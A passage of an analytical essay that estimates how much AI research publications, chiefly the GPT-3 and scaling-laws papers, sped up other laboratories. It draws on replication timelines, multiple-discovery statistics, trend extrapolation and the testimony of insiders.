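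OPT-175B may not have ended the wait for a replication of GPT-3. Cottier counted a replication as successful if its performance came within 2% of the original, and OPT-175B's accuracy was about 2% lower on average over 14 tests. Readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse in practice. Cottier replied that if he were starting again, he would probably not class it as a successful replication. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu, came out in August 2022 and was probably better than GPT-3, but it was not a copy.

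Most developers did not try to copy GPT-3. Cottier found nine other models of similar size and purpose that had been trained by then, all of which changed the recipe in some way. The only other declared attempt at a replica came from EleutherAI, an independent research collective, which aimed for 175 billion parameters but reached only 20 billion with GPT-NeoX-20B. An estimator who counts only replicas will therefore find very few followers of GPT-3 in its first two years, while one who counts every large language model will find many, including some that would have existed anyway.

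Models that companies never announced are missing from the record too. One reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic, whose founders included people who had made GPT-3, had matched it internally by about mid-2021. If so, GPT-3 spread faster than the public record suggests. But those founders brought their knowledge from their previous employer, so Anthropic's model would be weak evidence about the paper's effect.

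### Copied choices

A paper's influence on a model is easier to prove when the developers made the same arbitrary choices as the paper. The clearest case is EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. Developers have to fix many settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts, such as the number of layers in the network and the size of each adjustment to its parameters. Finding good ones means training many trial models. EleutherAI did not have the resources to do this for a model of 20 billion parameters, so it based its settings on the ones in the GPT-3 paper, and its own paper states both the source and the reason.

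Copied mistakes should be even stronger evidence of a paper's influence. Two laboratories can independently find the same best value, but they are less likely to make the same error by chance. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending extra computation mostly on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that this advice was wrong. If large models trained in 2020 and 2021 were too big for the amount of data they were trained on, that would suggest their developers had read the advice.

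Cottier writes in his summary for Rethink Priorities that models like GPT-3 "roughly followed" Kaplan's laws. This is partly true by definition, because his longer account classes a model as GPT-3-like only if its training data was enough to follow the established scaling laws approximately. A model whose developers ignored those laws might never have entered his list. Gundlach and colleagues also found it unclear whether many developers were following the rule. A proper test would need a list of all the large models of those years, chosen without regard to their data, with each model's size and amount of training data taken from its own paper.

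A shared mistake would not prove that a developer had followed Kaplan's paper. A laboratory that repeated Kaplan's experiments in the same way would have made the same error without reading the paper. A developer might also have been short of text, or copied GPT-3's amount of data without thinking about scaling laws.

A paper can also influence a laboratory by slowing it down. Cottier estimates that Hoffmann's rule gives the same performance as Kaplan's for roughly a third of the computation. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the conversion in the previous section implies that a laboratory lost up to five months by following Kaplan's advice when it would otherwise have found a better rule. In that case, its use of Kaplan's rule would be proof that the paper influenced it and evidence that this part of the paper slowed it down. Kaplan and colleagues could still have sped up the field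 overall by persuading people to train larger models.

It is also informative when a lab did not copy. Meta, EleutherAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs built on Megatron-LM, training software released by the chip maker Nvidia. Google and DeepMind trained PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla with other tools, largely their own. These two labs seem to have needed little outside help with engineering, which fits Cottier's view that the most important thing they took from GPT-3 was the knowledge that such a model was worth building. A finished model doesn't show whether its developers learned this from GPT-3.

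### Counting the time saved, step by step

Another approach is to split a project into steps and ask how much time each would have taken without the published help. Cottier did this for the two declared replications of GPT-3. His estimates come with 90% intervals:

| Material | Did OpenAI release it? | Developer | Time that access saved, or would have saved | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Yes | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
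| Training code | No | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code | No | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Training data, with code to prepare it | No | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

In his shorter summary, Cottier estimates the first figure at one month, with an interval from zero to three months, so it is a rough guess.

Only the first row is a speed-up from the GPT-3 paper. The other three estimate how much OpenAI delayed the replicas by not releasing more. Crediting the sum of all four rows to the paper would overstate its effect by months. Even the savings for one developer may not be additive, since EleutherAI could write code and collect data at the same time.

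In Cottier's estimates, the time saved by publishing training code depends heavily on who uses it. EleutherAI's volunteers worked on their code for more than a year, most of them far less than full-time, so Cottier judged that having OpenAI's code would have saved them more than a month. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B covers about 11 weeks, so Meta had much less time to save. Cottier was 90% confident that releasing training code a year or more late speeds up the leading developers' next models by no more than a month, because they already have private code that does the same job.

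Cottier also estimated, partly by guesswork, how much a developer saves in computing costs by using GPT-3's published hyperparameters. A researcher who had trained large models at a company told him that the search for good settings takes maybe 10% of a project's computation, and certainly between 1% and 30%. Cottier's own first guess had been 35%. He gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own and arrived at 16%. He then halved this to 8%, with an interval from 1% to 20%, because a developer without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of other published models, but these were worse, so the developer would still have had to run some trials. For a replica like OPT-175B, 8% comes to about $440,000.

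The halving is the only step that accounts for what would have happened without the publication, and it is pure judgement. But Cottier at least makes this step openly, so a critic can replace the half with another fraction, whereas a citation count includes no estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

An 8% saving is a compute multiplier of 1/0.92, or 1.087. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that equals ln 1.087 / ln 15 ≈ 0.031 years, or about 11 days. The ends of Cottier's interval correspond to about one day and 30 days. The 11-day estimate is close to the two weeks he estimated for EleutherAI, but the two are not independent because both start from his view of how expensive the search is.

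The step-by-step method gives small numbers partly because it only counts time saved after a project begins. It can show that published settings saved EleutherAI a couple of weeks, but not whether EleutherAI would have tried to train such a model without GPT-3. A group that sets out to copy a model clearly would not have done so without the original. For OPT-175B, the estimated savings are a few weeks, but Meta started the project about 17 months after GPT-3 was published. The main thing a paper like GPT-3 could change is the decision to begin, and Cottier could only guess at that effect, which he put at six months for DeepMind and Google. He describes many of his numbers as uncertain by a factor of ten and warns that they come from a few cases in one narrow field.

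### How much does a follower owe to the leader?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works from the top down and estimates how much of a follower's whole progress comes from the leader. Gan is an economist, and his subject is how long a country that paused its AI development would stay ahead of a rival that didn't. In his model the follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

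Here a is the speed of the follower's own research and G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower. Each month, the follower closes a fixed share δ of the gap by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. The follower has less to learn as the gap closes.

Suppose the leader stops. The follower first catches up quickly, then slows as the supply of new things to learn runs out, and finishes the distance mostly on its own research. If G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and u = δG₀ / a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment, then the follower needs

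catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

The leader's ordinary lead, measured in months, is the time the follower would take to cover the gap at its initial speed, or G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead removes everything but u:

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Given the lead and the catch-up time, we can solve for u. The share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is then u / (1 + u).

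Gan takes both inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development. The scenario has a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months.

| Lead | Catch-up time / lead | u | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

These shares follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured them. Gan calls the corresponding figure in his fuller model, 81%, "model-implied rather than directly measured". A follower that relied entirely on its own research, at a steady pace, would close a six-month lead in six months. The scenario assumes 12, and the simple version of the model can explain the extra six only by fading diffusion. It therefore attributes to diffusion any delay that has another cause, such as later steps being harder. The shares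 are also sensitive to the catch-up time, which is itself a guess. With a six-month lead, a catch-up time of 9 months gives 58% and one of 18 months gives 94%.

The scenario is also set in the near future, when AI systems can already do the work of machine-learning engineers, so the 58–94% cannot be applied to GPT-3 in 2020. It cannot be divided among publications either, because the scenario does not separate papers from other ways of learning, such as hiring the leader's staff or studying its products.

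Even a well-measured share would overstate what the follower would lose if the leader stopped publishing. Gan's follower does a fixed amount of its own research, even when diffusion stops. A real laboratory that could no longer read about a method would assign some of its people to look for it, and some of them would succeed.

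## When would the result have arrived without the paper?

We can't observe the rediscovery delay for a paper that did appear, but we can estimate it in two ways. One is to use how often separate groups make the same discovery to estimate how soon another group would have made this one. The other is to extend the trend in a field's earlier results and see when it would have reached the new one. Scaling laws are a good test of the first method because similar papers came before them. Cottier used the second to estimate how early GPT-3 was.

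### Do most discoveries happen more than once?

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the list for being imprecise about what counts as the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton later assembled 264 cases, by the economist Carolyn Stein's count, and drew a much stronger conclusion from them.

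In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) called a discovery that several people make independently a multiple, and one that only a single person makes a singleton. He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that singletons are what need explaining. They occur, he argued, because one person's publication forestalls the others who would have made the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke recounts one argument for Merton's view, which is that scientists care so much about being first that they must expect somebody else to get there. Another argument uses the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished, and whose discoveries other people made again without knowing of his work.

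Even if someone else would eventually have produced almost any result, the wait could be long. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that historians know who succeeded but seldom know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He argued that if a funding body cut its support to a single grant because a discovery looked certain, the result might become "anything but inevitable" for some time. He also thought that one exceptional scientist does the work of many less talented ones. So the delay depends on how many capable people are working on the problem, and a small field can lose a lot of time when one strong group drops out.

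A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the singletons. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that do have a total to compare with. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 scientists about their current project, and 1.2% replied that someone else had already published the result. If the average respondent was halfway through, about 2.5% of projects end this way. Painter and colleagues studied 3,488 technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers used. For 5.6% of them, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year, but some of those papers may have shared an author, and Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible. The figure for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about 0.02%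 of the successful applications from roughly the same period.

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, wrote an algorithm that collects such cases automatically. Researchers who credit two papers with the same finding tend to cite them side by side in one bracket, so the algorithm looks for pairs that are repeatedly cited this way. It found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, and journals had often printed the two papers back to back in the same issue. This is fewer than one paper in a thousand, but Clancy warns against reading it as the rate of such cases, because the algorithm requires at least five citations to each paper and the full text of at least three papers that cite both. It also misses pairs in which one paper took nearly all the citations, and projects that a team abandoned after seeing a rival's paper, which are the cases in which publication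 did most to stop a second discovery.

### Races to solve a protein

The best measurements of how closely one discovery follows another come from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each protein has a shape that anyone can check, so two teams working on the same protein are after the same result. Journals require researchers to deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records the deposit date and keeps the structure hidden until release, usually two to six months later and close to publication.

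Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find races. They counted a race when a team had deposited its structure before a rival released one for the same or a very similar protein, so the team that released later must have finished its structure without seeing the rival's. They excluded cases where the releases were less than two weeks apart. Between 1999 and 2017 they found 1,611 races involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

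In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data on an enzyme complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before Leiden and released it in June 2013, two months before Leiden. The Leiden team wrote in its paper that the two structures were essentially identical. Without the Irvine paper, biologists would have had the structure two months later.

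The average gap in these races was a little over four months (0.36 years). This is almost a direct measurement of a rediscovery delay, since the losing team had already finished and the winner's paper could do little to change when the losing team's result arrived. But the archive releases every structure within a year of its deposit, so this method cannot detect gaps longer than a year. The average also applies only to the 5% of projects that had a rival so close behind.

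Hill and Stein separately studied teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival released one. On average, these teams released theirs 2.13 years (about 26 months) after the rival. In the meantime they had changed their plans, adding more proteins to the paper and choosing titles that mentioned "function" or "mechanism" more often and "structure" less. They were also more likely to solve their protein by using an existing structure as a pattern, which the winner had just given them. They took 1.4 years (about 17 months) longer to get from data to release than the teams that had already deposited. If all of this extra time was a reaction to the rival's paper, they would otherwise have released their structures about nine months after the winner. If they were simply slower teams, the delay would have been closer to 26 months even without the rival's paper.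 Both figures leave out teams that gave up before depositing anything.

Scientists are poor judges of how close their rivals are. In a survey by Hill and Stein, 822 structural biologists estimated the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27% on average, while the actual rate in the archive was about 3%.

The proteins that teams raced to solve were also more important. Papers on them received 26 citations within five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Stein (2021), working with Hill, found that structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competitors and that teams finished them sooner. According to Clancy, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. The average of 2–3% is therefore too low for a result that everyone expects to matter. Clancy thinks the discoveries most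 at risk of a long delay are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

### From rivals to months

A simple model converts the number of rivals into a delay. Suppose each of n other groups has the same chance p of finding and publishing the result within a year, as long as nobody else has. Then

mean delay in years = 1 / (n × h), where h = −ln(1 − p)

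If one rival has a 50% chance each year of reaching the result, the hazard rate h is 0.693 and the mean delay is 1.44 years, or about 17 months. With three such rivals, the mean falls to about 6 months. The mean is longer than the typical delay because a few waits are very long. With one rival, there is an even chance that the result arrives within 12 months.

| Yearly chance for each group | 1 rival | 3 rivals | 10 rivals |
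|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 114 months | 38 | 11 |
| 25% | 42 | 14 | 4 |
| 50% | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| 75% | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Clancy applies the same reasoning to a whole field. His figures for an ordinary paper put the chance that anyone publishes a given result at 2–3% a year. At that rate, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67%, and the mean delay is more than 30 years. At 10% a year, a plausible figure for an important paper, the chance falls to 12% and the mean delay to about nine and a half years. People who say that a method was "in the air" have something like the bottom rows of the table in mind. We can't tell from the model which row is right, and its assumptions are also open to doubt.

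An estimate can assume that the chance of discovery stays the same every year or that it rises. Merton described the usual hypothesis as one in which discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have built up and enough people are paying attention, so the chance should rise over time. At a constant 2% chance each year, a discovery becomes as likely as not after about 34 years. If the chance starts at 2% and doubles every year, that takes about five years. The rising chance probably fits AI results that depend on large training runs better, because a run of a given size gets cheaper each year and more companies can afford it.

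The formula also assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently, but AI researchers read the same papers, buy the same chips and move between the same companies. Suppose three groups each have a 50% chance of getting the result in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that all three fail that year is 12.5%. If they are all missing the same idea, they fail together, and the probability is 50%. The mean delay is then 17 months, however many groups there are. Sharing can also shorten the wait, because a hint from one group raises the chances of the others. An estimator who treats several laboratories as independent therefore needs some reason to think they were taking different approaches.

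Evidence for p and n is the hardest to find. A rival who reads the paper stops looking or, like the biologists who had not yet deposited, turns to a different question. So if no one else makes the discovery in the years after a paper appears, that is almost no evidence about how long a second discovery would have taken without the paper.

Clancy looks at two international conflicts that kept researchers from reading each other's work. In the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis said in 1990 that a Soviet colleague had just helped him with a problem that had stumped him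 for 20 years. Both cases suggest that separated groups often drift towards different problems rather than simply repeat each other's discoveries. But Clancy finds it far from clear that the end of the isolation greatly improved American mathematics, which may mean that both sides had already found the most important results. Laboratories that train similar networks for the same tests seem more like teams working on the same protein than like these mathematicians, but that is a judgement.

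### Scaling laws before Kaplan

In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that a model's error falls as a power law as its training data grows, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In September 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula for a model's error based on its size and the amount of training data, and used it to predict the performance of large models from small ones. Kaplan and colleagues published their paper in January 2020.

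The gaps between the three papers are 21 months and 4 months, an average of 12.5 months. If such papers appear at a constant rate, that would also be the expected wait for the next one. But two gaps are very little evidence. Under the same assumption, the 90% interval for the true average runs from about 5 months to nearly 6 years.

The three papers also found different things, the same objection critics raised to the 1922 list. Kaplan and colleagues concentrated on Transformer language models and added a law for computation and a rule for dividing a computing budget between data and model size. Their rule contradicted Hestness and colleagues, who had found that data should grow faster than the model. The delay therefore depends on which result is in question. It is zero for the general finding that error falls predictably with scale, because the field already had it. A year is a reasonable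 guess for a Transformer law that covers computation. The rule for dividing a budget was mistaken, so a longer delay would have been better.

Meanwhile companies were already building larger language models:

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| September 2019 | Megatron | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
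| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

The size of the largest model grew about elevenfold in the year before Turing-NLG, but the paper by Kaplan and colleagues can't have caused this growth. Megatron and T5 came out before it, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG only a month after it, too soon to have planned and trained the model in response. If Cottier's guess is right, even GPT-3 had finished training in October 2019, three months before the scaling-laws paper. OpenAI's staff could use their own results before publishing them, so the research may well have led to GPT-3, but the publication did not. A counterfactual without the paper should therefore still include GPT-3, though there is reason to delay or remove it in one without the research.

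Four companies had thus acted on the rough idea that larger models work better, apparently without needing a published law. The general result had been available for about two years with little effect, and it is hard to name a company that spent more on a model because of the Hestness or Rosenfeld papers.

Merton knew of many similar cases, in which researchers ignored a published finding until someone else found it again. He argued that making a discovery isn't enough to bring it into a science. His own subject was an example. He named more than fifteen writers, from Macaulay to Einstein, who had noticed that different people often make the same discovery independently, and complained that hardly anyone had built on the observation. He thought repeated discoveries were useful because they made it more likely that other researchers would take up the finding.

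The estimate should include both the time until someone finds the result and the time from then until someone acts on it. For scaling laws, the second was probably longer. Even with a published formula, a company had to risk millions of dollars on the curve continuing beyond the largest model yet trained. Cottier thinks GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to pay for more computation than the other leading developers, Google in particular.

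To estimate when another company would have trained a model on the scale of GPT-3, n should therefore be the number of companies that could afford one, and p the chance that a given company's managers would decide to train one within a year. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had each trained a model of at least 8 billion parameters, so three is a sensible value for n. The delay is then 6 months if p is 50% and 14 months if p is 25%. These values of p are guesses about managers' decisions, and they depend little on how many people had read about scaling laws.

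### How far ahead of the trend was GPT-3?

Cottier asked when experts, just before GPT-3 appeared, would have expected a model like it. By averaging three estimates, he arrived at 11 months after the actual date, with a 90% interval from 5 to 17 months.

Cottier began with data from the research group Epoch on the computation used to train AI systems. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the average trend reached that level in June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier considered this date too late because the average system uses far less computation than the most expensive one, so he looked at how far individual models lie above the trend. Language models with ten times the trend's computation were common, and Google's chatbot Meena was one in January 2020. The trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's computation in late July 2020, so a model with ten times the trend's computation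 could have been expected to match GPT-3's only two months after the paper. His third figure, 12 months, comes from a remark by one researcher.

| Estimate | Months after May 2020 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Trend, for a model ten times above it | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's remark | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | | 100% | 10.9 |

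The 11-month answer depends mostly on the weight we give the average trend, an estimate that Cottier expected to be too late. At a weight of 30%, it contributes 7.5 of the 11 months. If we drop it and keep the relative weights of the other two estimates, the answer is 4.9 months. If we cut its weight to 10% and give the difference to the tenfold estimate, the answer is 6.3 months. Equal weights give 13 months.

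The tenfold allowance matters just as much. Cottier's readings from the plot imply that the computation used for language models grew sixfold to sevenfold a year, so each factor of ten in the allowance moves the expected date by about 15 months. With no allowance, GPT-3 arrived about 17 months ahead of the trend. Google's 2016 translation system used roughly 345 times as much computation as the trend predicted, and Cottier set it aside as too extreme to have shaped expectations. If experts had thought another such outlier possible, a model like GPT-3 would have been due in the autumn of 2018, making OpenAI about 20 months late.

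The interval from 5 to 17 months is too narrow. Cottier gave each of the three estimates a margin of about 10 months either way. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel in the average, leaving a margin of 10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²), or about 6 months, which is what he reports. But two of the estimates use the same data and much the same trend, so an error in the trend would affect both. If the errors in those two are perfectly correlated, the margin grows to about 8 months and the interval runs from 3 to 19 months. Cottier acknowledges the overlap and writes that his interval should probably be wider.

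Another drawback of averaging is that it suits three noisy measurements of one quantity, but the 2-month estimate is about an exceptional model and the 25-month estimate is about an average one. Neither falls within the interval from 5 to 17 months. If exactly one of the three estimates is right, with probabilities equal to Cottier's weights, the 90% interval instead runs from about 6 months late to 31 months early. This wider interval more fairly reflects how much the data can establish.

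The table of model sizes allows a rough check that doesn't use Epoch's trend. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Turing-NLG. At the pace of growth from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, a model that size would have arrived eleven and a half months after Turing-NLG, in early 2021, so GPT-3 was about 8 months early. At the slower pace from Megatron to Turing-NLG, it was about a year early. Both figures are close to Cottier's 11 months, but they depend on a few models, and more parameters don't always mean more computation.

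DeepMind's Gopher is another check. If GPT-3 was 11 months early, experts would have expected a model of its kind in April 2021, yet DeepMind finished training Gopher, a larger model, in December 2020. Either GPT-3 sped DeepMind up by at least four months or the expected date was too late. Cottier estimates a speed-up of six months, which means Gopher would otherwise have been ready around June 2021. That fits the trend fairly well, but both numbers rest partly on his judgement. DeepMind also didn't publish Gopher until a year after training it. Without GPT-3, one laboratory might have had a model of that quality by the middle of 2021 while the rest of the field still waited for a publication.

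GPT-3's 11-month lead over the trend measures how surprising it was, not how much it sped up the field. Cottier notes that expecting a result by a certain date doesn't guarantee that no equivalent would have come sooner. Publications also affect the trend itself. If the fitted data include models that developers built after May 2020 because of GPT-3, the line rises too steeply and GPT-3 looks less early than it was. The comparison removes the whole model, not just the paper, so 11 months would be too long for the paper alone. Any effect on a distant milestone also depends on how much of the speedup lasts, so 11 months is a poor estimate of how much the GPT-3 paper brought forward advanced AI.

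## How far can the testimony of laboratory insiders be trusted?

Training trends suggest that GPT-3 came early, but they don't show what DeepMind or Google would have built without it. People who worked there can answer part of that question because they know which projects had staff and computers before a paper appeared, whether managers changed the plan afterwards, and who argued for the change. Sometimes they are the only source for a date. A senior OpenAI employee told Toby Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out", which readers of the paper could not have known.

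Insiders can remember what their laboratory had planned, but they can only guess what it would have done without the paper, because they never saw that happen. They do have better information for that guess than an outsider has.

Insiders may not have much better information than outsiders. Buck and Anders tried to estimate the difference in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Buck, an outside safety researcher who often talks to company staff, guesses that an insider's access would help him about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. Staff he asked gave similar answers. He also thinks that a technical employee's access closes more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. The information that employee still lacks could easily include a budget decision.

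### Two accounts of GPT-3

Cottier collected two statements that seem to conflict. Geoffrey Irving said that DeepMind was already scaling up language models, which his colleagues wanted for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". An unnamed researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who had trained large models, thought GPT-3 had probably moved other laboratories in the same direction "about a year earlier than they otherwise would have". The researcher said that several groups were already training larger and larger models, but that not everyone saw that size was the main ingredient.

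Both can be right, since Irving spoke about DeepMind and the other researcher spoke about "other labs" in general. Suppose DeepMind gained 4 months and four other laboratories gained 14 months each. The average gain across the five is then 12 months, three times DeepMind's gain.

They may also have meant different events. A team can begin scaling up for its own research long before managers agree to pay for a very large training run. GPT-3 could have had no effect on when the team began scaling up but a large effect on when managers agreed to pay for the run.

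The dates limit how much the GPT-3 paper could have sped up DeepMind's work on Gopher. Gopher's final training run began about five months after the paper came out. Cottier's best guess is that DeepMind gained six months. If the paper only made the team work faster, the team would have had to do 11 months of work in those five, or 2.2 times its earlier pace. At 1.5 times its earlier pace, it would have gained two and a half months. A six-month gain is still possible if the paper led DeepMind to pay for so large a run, or if news of GPT-3 reached DeepMind before the paper did. Cottier notes that Irving didn't make clear whether "GPT-3" meant inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity.

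Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in the month when, by Cottier's guess, GPT-3 finished training. The work he described began before the paper came out, so it can't have depended on the paper, but it may have depended on what people had learned at OpenAI. An estimator who removes OpenAI's research from the alternative history therefore can't assume that DeepMind would have started when it did.

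### Where testimony goes wrong

Insiders who look back on a publication know what followed it, so their accounts are open to hindsight bias. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in a talk at Stanford that Google "for sure messed up in that we underinvested" after it published the Transformer paper in 2017 (Brin 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). In the same passage, he said that Google was "too scared" to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", and that OpenAI "ran with it" (Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*). His view that Google should have spent more in 2017 relies on knowing that the spending would have paid off. Hindsight bias can make a speed-up look smaller than it was, because a witness who now finds a result obvious will tend to say that somebody would soon have reached it anyway.

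In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind employee tries to correct for hindsight. The writer says the value of training on the whole internet "seems obvious now" but was far from clear in 2019. The essay attributes OpenAI's success to its focus on engineering, its willingness to work without a measurable target and its willingness to take risks. But the same three traits would also have explained a failure if GPT-3 had disappointed.

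Insiders also have reasons to claim credit or avoid blame. After Elon Musk sued OpenAI, OpenAI (2025) told the court that he "had nothing to do with" ChatGPT, though the same filing acknowledged that he had helped launch the company and had sat on its board. The claim is plausible if it means that Musk didn't work on the product, but much weaker if it means that ChatGPT would have been unaffected had he never helped start OpenAI. People who argue about a publication can also choose the comparison that suits their case. Someone accused of hastening dangerous AI has a motive to give a low estimate, while someone raising money has a motive to give a high one. Christiano's estimate for his own RLHF work should therefore be compared with estimates from people who had no part in it.

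Loyalty to an employer affects what insiders tell interviewers. Buck says that the researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of. Such testimony can be slanted even if every sentence is true. The parts of a statement that the employer would have preferred to leave out deserve more trust. For example, Irving's admission that a rival's model gave DeepMind a push deserves more trust than his remark that DeepMind had already started, which is good for its reputation. Brin admits that Google underinvested, but the fear he cites of what a chatbot might say makes Google look careful as well as slow.

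Most insiders know one laboratory well and the others by rumour. Buck has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about training models by reinforcement learning to reason step by step, and that it wrongly assumed other companies knew of the method. According to a *Book review* of a recent history of DeepMind, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. In both accounts, OpenAI thought its rivals were closer than they were. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed also overestimated how close their rivals were. If AI researchers share this habit, staff at the laboratory that published first will underestimate how long others would have needed, and so underestimate the speed-up.

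The last problem comes from interviewers asking how much a publication sped things up, rather than what people decided because of it. Cottier used the unnamed researcher's answer, "about a year", in his 11-month estimate. But that answer leaves unclear which laboratories moved, what they would have done a year later, and whether the researcher was imagining a world without the paper or without the model. No one can check it against memory either, because nobody lived through the alternative. People do remember their decisions, and those can be checked against dates and witnesses.

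### Records made at the time

The best check on a recollection is a document written before the outcome was known. On 12 June 2019, eleven months before the GPT-3 paper, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of other laboratories while they competed at games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

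His example was BERT, Google's language model. Microsoft had "the template for the model", he wrote, but needed about six months to train its own version of the larger BERT because its computing systems weren't good enough. Google had BERT for at least six months before that, which gave it a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this". According to The Decoder, which reported on the emails when they came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google, "this" was probably an investment in OpenAI.

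The exchange is valuable because it records a reason, a date and probably a decision, all from before GPT-3. It suggests that BERT had two effects. Microsoft copied the design but still needed six months of work, and the difficulty of copying it then helped persuade Microsoft to invest in OpenAI. A Google paper may therefore have sped up one of Google's main rivals, an effect that citation counts would not show. But the paper doesn't deserve all the credit. Scott also reported that models like BERT had raised one measure of how well Google Search answered questions by ten percentage points, and Microsoft was tracking that measure whether or not Google published anything.

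Scott was also arguing for spending money, which gave him a reason to stress the gap. He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Eight months later it announced Turing-NLG, a larger model than Google's T5. One large model doesn't prove that Microsoft had caught up everywhere, but an estimator who took "multiple years" literally would have overestimated how long Microsoft needed to train one. The public copy of the email also has long redactions, and lawyers choose exhibits that help their side.

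Scott's email makes Brin's account look incomplete. In 2019 Scott named Google Brain, a Google research group, as one of three laboratories whose ambition was driving everything from chips to data centres. Brin remembers Google investing too little. They can both be right, because Scott was comparing Google with Microsoft, and Brin was comparing it with what he now thinks it should have done. A historian with only Brin's account might conclude that Google did little with language models before GPT-3, and so give the GPT-3 paper too much credit.

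In another case, the old document supports the later memory. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby met Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, repeatedly over almost three years after ChatGPT came out. In UX Magazine's excerpt from the resulting book, *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis says he misjudged language models because he thought a machine had to act in the world to understand what words refer to. His original business plan for DeepMind had dismissed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" as "mistaken yet highly influential". He also told Mallaby that five or ten years earlier he would have given a number of possible human behaviours that he now thinks is far too high. The business plan can't confirm what he would have said.

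The plan makes Irving's remark easier to understand. If the head of the laboratory doubted that language could lead to general intelligence, a team could still scale up models for its own purposes, but it would need a stronger argument to get a large budget. According to the *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. The review also quotes Hassabis telling Mallaby, five months after ChatGPT took off, "This is wartime". The larger change at DeepMind may therefore have been a response to ChatGPT rather than to the GPT-3 paper.

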